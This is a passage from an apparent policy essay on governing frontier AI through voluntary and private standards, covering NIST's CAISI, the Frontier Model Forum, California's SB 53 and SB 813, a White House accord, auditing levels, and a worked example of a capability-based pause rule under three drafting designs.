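Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the work on frontier models. The Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and gave it more emphasis on national security and helping American industry. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. As the Safety Institute, it drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which reached a second draft in January 2025. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks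 with little supervision.

In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts". It collects suggestions, prepares a preliminary text on a subject such as how to document or test a model, and offers it to private standards bodies, which put it through their usual consensus process. This could save a committee months of work. Writing the first draft also gives NIST the same advantage that the contractors' association had with ConsensusDocs 200. It is better for NIST to have that advantage than a single manufacturer because NIST has no product to sell, though its priorities can change with the administration.

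#### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as those four companies, Amazon and Meta. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, supports a fund for safety research, and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information between firms. Felstead notes that very few details about how the sharing works are public.

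Customers, civil-society groups and governments are not members, so its texts resemble those of a trade association. The members know more than almost anyone about how frontier models fail, and they can agree on a testing method quickly because they don't have to persuade a consumer group. They can also agree that an expensive measure is unnecessary, and no member would have much reason to object.

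Competition law limits what frontier AI developers can agree to do together. Felstead discusses several ways they could cooperate, including joint testing, common technical standards and an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. A pause could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, one of the things antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead thinks even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage useful cooperation, and Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what was allowed. Felstead proposes legislation or official guidance to protect safety work. *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* are a reason to keep that protection narrow, since in both cases manufacturers used a safety argument against a rival's product.

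#### California's two approaches

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. This requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The framework must describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that fails to follow its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

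The law thus gives force to a text that the company wrote for itself. It names no particular standard and requires a company only to describe its approach to the relevant standards, not to meet them. "Industry consensus" is also narrower than consensus in ISO's sense, because it can leave out everyone outside the industry. A developer could reasonably claim industry consensus for a practice that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum supported and every consumer group opposed.

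SB 53 does make the frameworks public, so critics can compare them and ask why one company tests for something that another ignores. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. In its original form, the bill would have had the state's attorney general license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each organization would have written its own safety requirements and certified developers that met them. A certified developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm its model caused.

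Supporters of SB 813 hoped that expert bodies could update their rules faster than a legislature. However, a developer could have chosen the most lenient certifier. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sceptical users limit this, but under SB 813 the certificate would have been valuable in court even if the public thought it worthless. The attorney general would have had to limit it instead. The bill did not pass in 2025.

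#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

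Meta and xAI both signed the accord, although Meta had rejected the European Code and xAI had accepted only one chapter of it. They may have preferred the accord's content, or found it easier to accept a promise that carried no fines. An outside auditor could make the promise more demanding, but would need criteria. If the criteria come from each company's own framework, the audit will show whether the company follows that framework. An audit against a common standard would also show whether the company's commitments are adequate.

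| Route | Who drafts | Who votes | Legal effect | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, after comments from nearly 1,000 participants | No participants; the Commission and AI Board judged it adequate | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | 21 full signatories in September 2026, and xAI for one chapter |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | National standards bodies | Presumption of conformity once the Commission cites a standard; high-risk systems only | First standard cited in 2026, before the duties apply |
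| ISO/IEC 42001 | International committee of national experts | Countries | None by itself; unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty | Certificates held by Anthropic and large cloud companies |
| NIST and CAISI | Federal staff, after public comment | Nobody outside the agency | Voluntary, but can support a legal defence in Texas | Voluntary testing agreements with developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | None by itself; could count as industry best practice under SB 53 | Information-sharing arrangement with few public details |
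| California SB 53 | Each developer writes its own framework | The legislature voted on the law, but nobody votes on the frameworks | Penalties for breaking a published framework | Publication compulsory since January 2026 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Licensed private bodies | Left to each body | Would have given certified developers a defence in court | None |
| White House accord | The administration and the companies | Nobody; six companies signed | Voluntary and unenforceable | Signatures in September 2026 |

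## Do the conditions for acceptance hold for frontier AI?

An owner who signs a bad building contract loses money and has a reason to demand a better form next time. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients have probably never signed anything with the model's developer. They bear part of the risk, but nobody bargained for them when the developer decided how much testing was enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes that affect them.

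Construction, like frontier AI, can harm people who signed no contract, such as a passer-by hit by falling scaffolding. The difference is one of degree. Harm from building work is mostly local, and building inspectors and a well-tested law of negligence help protect the passer-by, whereas a frontier model can harm people in countries whose governments have no authority over its developer.

Shared texts in building, freight and finance gained acceptance where some mix of six conditions held: repeated dealings between the opposing sides, organised representatives for each side, a benefit from using the same text, agreed ways to check compliance, time to learn from experience, and a disadvantage to staying out. Frontier AI partly meets some of these conditions and barely meets others.

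### Repeated dealings and organised sides

Developers deal repeatedly with cloud companies, large customers and governments. A bank that renews its access to a model every year can ask for better terms each time. Banks also have trade associations that could bargain on their behalf, as the German shippers' associations did with freight forwarders. A jointly drafted standard contract for AI services is therefore realistic on matters such as reliability and who pays when the service fails.

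A bank has much less reason to bargain on behalf of strangers, because it suffers if a model invents figures in a loan report but hardly at all if the model helps someone attack a hospital. Mueller and Yoo argue that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders have competing interests, which can stop any one group from dominating a standards body. That is plausible for disputes about prices or compatibility, but their rivalry gives outsiders little protection because all four groups earn more when AI spreads faster.

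The Frontier Model Forum can speak for six large developers, but the people exposed to the risks have only partial representatives. Consumer groups speak mainly for people who use the products, unions for workers, and campaign groups for their supporters. MSI Integrity found a similar gap in schemes for industries such as clothing and palm oil, but garment workers know they are affected and could elect a representative, whereas nobody knows in advance who a future cyberattack will hit. An elected government probably comes closest to representing the potential victims, though only those who live in its country.

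Repeated dealings also help less when the harm is severe. German forwarders and shippers could tolerate rival texts for a year and then resume talks, but people killed or ruined by a disaster cannot negotiate better terms afterwards.

### What developers gain from a common text

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that AI systems depend much less on worldwide uniformity than the internet does. A chatbot works equally well whatever safety rules its rivals follow, so a common rule lacks the network benefit that keeps shipping companies using the same edition of a charter.

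Developers could still gain from common tests and reports. If six developers must satisfy four regulators that each require a different test, they produce 24 reports. A test that all four regulators accept would cut this to six. Customers and auditors would also learn how to read the results.

A common limit on risk is harder to agree on, because a developer may do best if its rivals hold back and it does not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that developers share much of the risk of a catastrophe through the industry's reputation. Suppose a disaster would cost six developers $60 billion in lost business, split evenly. One of them can earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model early, but doing so raises the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The early release adds $600 million to the industry's expected losses, but the developer bears only $100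 million of that, so it can still expect to gain $100 million. These figures leave out the harm to people outside the industry.

### Agreed ways to check compliance

Experts on frontier AI often disagree about what to measure, whereas a building inspector can check a staircase with a tape measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and finds unresolved problems at every one, including how to set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate likelihood and severity, and decide whether to deploy a model.

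Under existing standards, an organisation begins by stating what its system is for. That is easy for software that analyses X-rays, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Its developer therefore also has to consider foreseeable misuse, which depends on how people prompt the model and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses of their systems.

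They sort the open problems into three groups. The paper proposes no solutions, but the groups suggest what a drafting committee could do:

- Where experts agree on a good practice and companies apply it badly, a standard can simply require it.
- Where AI companies' new practices clash with established risk management, drafters have to reconcile two groups of experts or choose between them.
- Where researchers lack a reliable measure, a precise rule may give false confidence. A standard could instead require companies to disclose their methods and how uncertain the results are.

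A committee can't use the survey to determine which problems are most urgent. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe them.

Outside auditors could make any of these requirements more credible. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to information that the public can't see. They define four levels of assurance:

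| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and their recommended baseline |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a fuller look at the whole company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

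An auditor today can therefore catch some broken promises but can't be sure that a company has disclosed its worst test results.

### Time to learn from experience

The American Institute of Architects revises A201 once a decade, while AI developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. This is sensible, but it leaves less time to build up the rulings and habits that made older forms valuable.

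Mueller and Yoo use computing thresholds to show how quickly a rule can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing. Developers have also found ways to improve a model by using more computing when it answers a question, which isn't included in the training total.

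They conclude that private bodies can adapt faster than legislatures. But the example mainly shows that training compute is an unreliable measure of danger, and a private committee could have chosen the same measure. The committee's advantage would be correcting the mistake sooner, but JTC 21 took 41 months to get its first AI standard into the *Official Journal*.

The worst failures are also too harmful for drafters to rely on learning from them, the way builders learn from late deliveries. Drafters would need to learn from near misses, which they can do only if companies report them.

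### A cost for staying out

This condition holds best in Europe. A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to satisfy the AI Office, which can fine it.

Mueller and Yoo rely partly on the threat that the US government will regulate if voluntary standards fail. The threat works only if companies believe it, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. California's SB 53 doesn't make up for this, because it sets no common standard for companies to meet.

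Lawsuits could also make it costly to ignore a standard. A court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, as Mueller and Yoo note, so a company that ignored the standard might find it harder to defend itself. This helps a victim who can trace the harm to a particular model, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

### The case for private standards

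Mueller and Yoo call private consensus standards the most promising "second-best" option for governing AI. Firms can reject a bad voluntary standard, but everyone has to follow a bad technical rule that a government imposes. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed.

Standards bodies also compete with each other. Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of slow debates at the IETF. Private bodies can also draw on experts whom governments can't afford, since companies have paid new AI PhDs as much as $800,000, and their standards can apply across borders without a treaty.

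Competition between standards works best when many people choose between them and experience the results. Anyone who used Wi-Fi, for example, could tell that it was fast. But only a handful of companies would choose between safety standards for frontier models, and outsiders would bear much of the added risk from a weaker standard. Mueller and Yoo expect a public backlash if developers move to a lenient body while civil-society groups stay in the old one and write a stricter standard. That backlash would require those groups to have the money and expertise to finish their standard, and the public to notice the difference.

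Large developers could also shape a standard so that smaller rivals can't afford to follow it. Mueller and Yoo suggest, as one remedy, requiring consensus within each class of participants. If civil-society members make up 15 per cent of a standards body and most of them object, the other 85 per cent can still declare a consensus under the usual definition. A separate test for each class would prevent this, but it would also give every class a veto, which would make delay worse.

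Carefully balancing the types of participant may not be enough either. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, organises its policy bodies by type of participant, but people still complain that the companies selling the names have too much influence.

Unsettled science is a problem for private drafters as well as for governments. In the 1980s ISO planned OSI, an ambitious set of network standards, before engineers knew what would work. Many governments supported OSI, but it proved too complex and lost to protocols that the IETF's engineers had already tested. Mueller and Yoo take this as a warning that premature standards may create an illusion of safety. They also recognise that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to avoidable harm.

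Speed is the weakest part of their case. They concede that standards bodies recreate many of the government's delays in order to be fair, and that short deadlines shut out groups with few staff. They also criticise ISO and IEC, which hear outsiders mainly through national bodies and charge 199 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001. Private drafting works well for test methods and reporting formats, because companies and customers can try them and discard the bad ones, but it is a much poorer way to decide how much risk third parties should bear.

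### What other industries suggest

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, using sources such as regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both industries, and concluded that voluntary programmes could be important in governing frontier AI.

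After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the industry an "unusually effective" case of self-regulation. INPO works mostly through peer pressure, which embarrasses the managers of badly run plants. The industry's mutual insurer also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums, so running a plant badly costs the company money as well.

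INPO also had a strong regulator behind it. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, which share a reputation, and it could have rare but very severe accidents. But most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers. Nuclear plants also needed a federal licence to operate. Aviation has an advantage over AI because everyone agrees on what a plane crash is and investigators can usually find the cause.

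Aviation and nuclear power are favourable examples, so they are better evidence of how voluntary programmes can succeed than of how often they do. Such efforts are rare, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, partly because governments developed many of the most powerful technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the research on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Some of that optimism may come from studying industries with good safety records.

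In workshops in 2022, two Washington think tanks looked at a different set of industries: banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which reports on the discussions, recommends retesting AI systems as they change, helping small firms comply, accrediting the organisations that certify others, and regularly checking whether standards work.

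The workplace safety case shows how slow rulemaking can be. Speakers said a new American rule goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. They also stressed the role of consensus bodies, because the workplace safety agency doesn't aim to write novel standards. An agency regulating frontier AI would have much less existing agreement to build on.

One idea for dealing with those who stay out came from the discussion of banking. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists that put pressure on countries to act against illicit finance. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the G7 countries discuss an equivalent for AI.

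Overall, the workshop cases resemble ordinary uses of AI more than they resemble frontier models. A medical device has a stated purpose, and anyone can meter a building's water use. The workshops also ended before ChatGPT was released, at a time when general-purpose models received much less attention.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger collection of case studies in 2023. He was most interested in voluntary standards for high-stakes work, especially those that later shaped regulation, and he asked for failures as well as successes. The roughly 40 studies range from biosafety and bank capital to eco-labels and drug testing in boxing. They address different questions, so they don't yield a success rate or a single conclusion. Simpson, Ortega and Trager wrote several of the aviation and nuclear studies, so the collection and their 2025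 paper are not fully independent evidence.

Karnofsky's impression was that standards often take a very long time to gain wide use. He cited bond credit ratings as a failure, because the agencies misjudged the risks and cautious institutions that relied on their ratings took on too much risk. AI auditors could cause a similar problem, since a trusted but mistaken certificate can encourage people to take more risk.

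The payment card industry's security standard may be one of the closest cases in the collection to frontier AI, because it has to deal with attackers who adapt. But card networks can penalise merchants who ignore the standard, and the networks and banks have their own reasons to prevent fraud. No company has both similar power over AI developers and a similar stake in preventing harm to outsiders.

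### One pause rule under three designs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that some early company safety policies included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. But companies could update these policies, so a promise to pause might not last.

Suppose a drafting body wants one rule that requires every developer to pause deployment if its model, working without human help, completes a simulated attack on a company's network in more than 10 per cent of test runs.

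The details of the test matter as much as the limit. Imagine one model that would succeed 20 per cent of the time over many runs, and another that would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The rule should stop the 20 per cent model and allow the 5 per cent model, but chance can produce the wrong result:

| Test | Chance that the 20% model passes | Chance that the 5% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 21% | 8% |
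| 50 runs | 5% | 4% |
| 100 runs | 0.6% | 1% |
| Three sets of 20 runs, with the company reporting the best | 50% | Under 0.1% |

A company allowed to repeat the short test and choose its best result therefore has an even chance of passing a model that succeeds twice as often as permitted. The calculation also assumes that the company tries equally hard each time to make the model succeed, which an outsider may struggle to check.

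#### Independent drafters with open comment

A small group of experts could probably write this rule within months, as the drafters of the European Code did with a much longer text. The experts don't need the developers' consent to finish, and they can reject a comment that merely protects a company's sales.

Independent experts would have trouble explaining why the limit should be 10 per cent and not 5 or 20, because success in a simulation is an uncertain guide to damage in the real world. Developers would attack the number as arbitrary. Public-interest groups could comment but not vote, so they might reject any concession the experts made to industry. The rule would be most likely to stall at adoption, when each developer decided whether to follow it. Independence doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing a limit, and the Code's drafters left each company to set its own.

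#### A committee with balanced votes

Suppose a committee of 30 considers the rule, with ten members from developers, ten from business customers, and ten from public-interest groups and universities. The developers want a limit of 30 per cent, and the public-interest members want 5 per cent.

Under a two-thirds rule, the other 20 members could outvote the developers if nobody abstained, but the developers might then ignore the standard. If each class had to reach its own consensus, either side could block the text. The developers could keep releasing models while the text was blocked, so they would have less reason to compromise, as in the Do Not Track talks. The committee might end the deadlock by requiring a pause at "a dangerous level of capability", but every company could interpret that phrase in its own favour.

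The rule would therefore probably stall during drafting. If the committee did agree on a number, outsiders would have better reason to accept it than one developers chose alone, provided the public-interest members had the time and expertise to challenge the developers' evidence. The committee would be more likely to agree on the test itself, including how many runs it requires and whether a company may try again. Customers want comparable results, and a careful developer gains if its rivals can't use an easier test.

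#### Company practice with outside auditors

Each company could instead set its own limit and hire an auditor to check compliance. This is the quickest design because no company has to persuade a competitor or a campaign group. It would also produce evidence about which tests work.

If one developer chose 10 per cent and another 30, an auditor could truthfully report that both had kept their promises. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures. But where no common limit exists, an auditor who declares 30 per cent too high is making a rule for the public without public authority, and may be paid by the company being audited.

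Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but these protections would also restrict auditors.

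The design would lose acceptance among people who never trusted the company's limit. It would also stall if a company refused to give auditors enough access, unless a regulator, insurer or large customer insisted on it.

Independent drafters are probably the best choice to set the limit for a rule like this one, as long as a public authority approves the limit and can act against companies that ignore it. A balanced committee could write the test, and auditors could check that companies ran it. The first limit should have an expiry date, because the drafters would choose it before anyone knew how well the simulation predicted real attacks.
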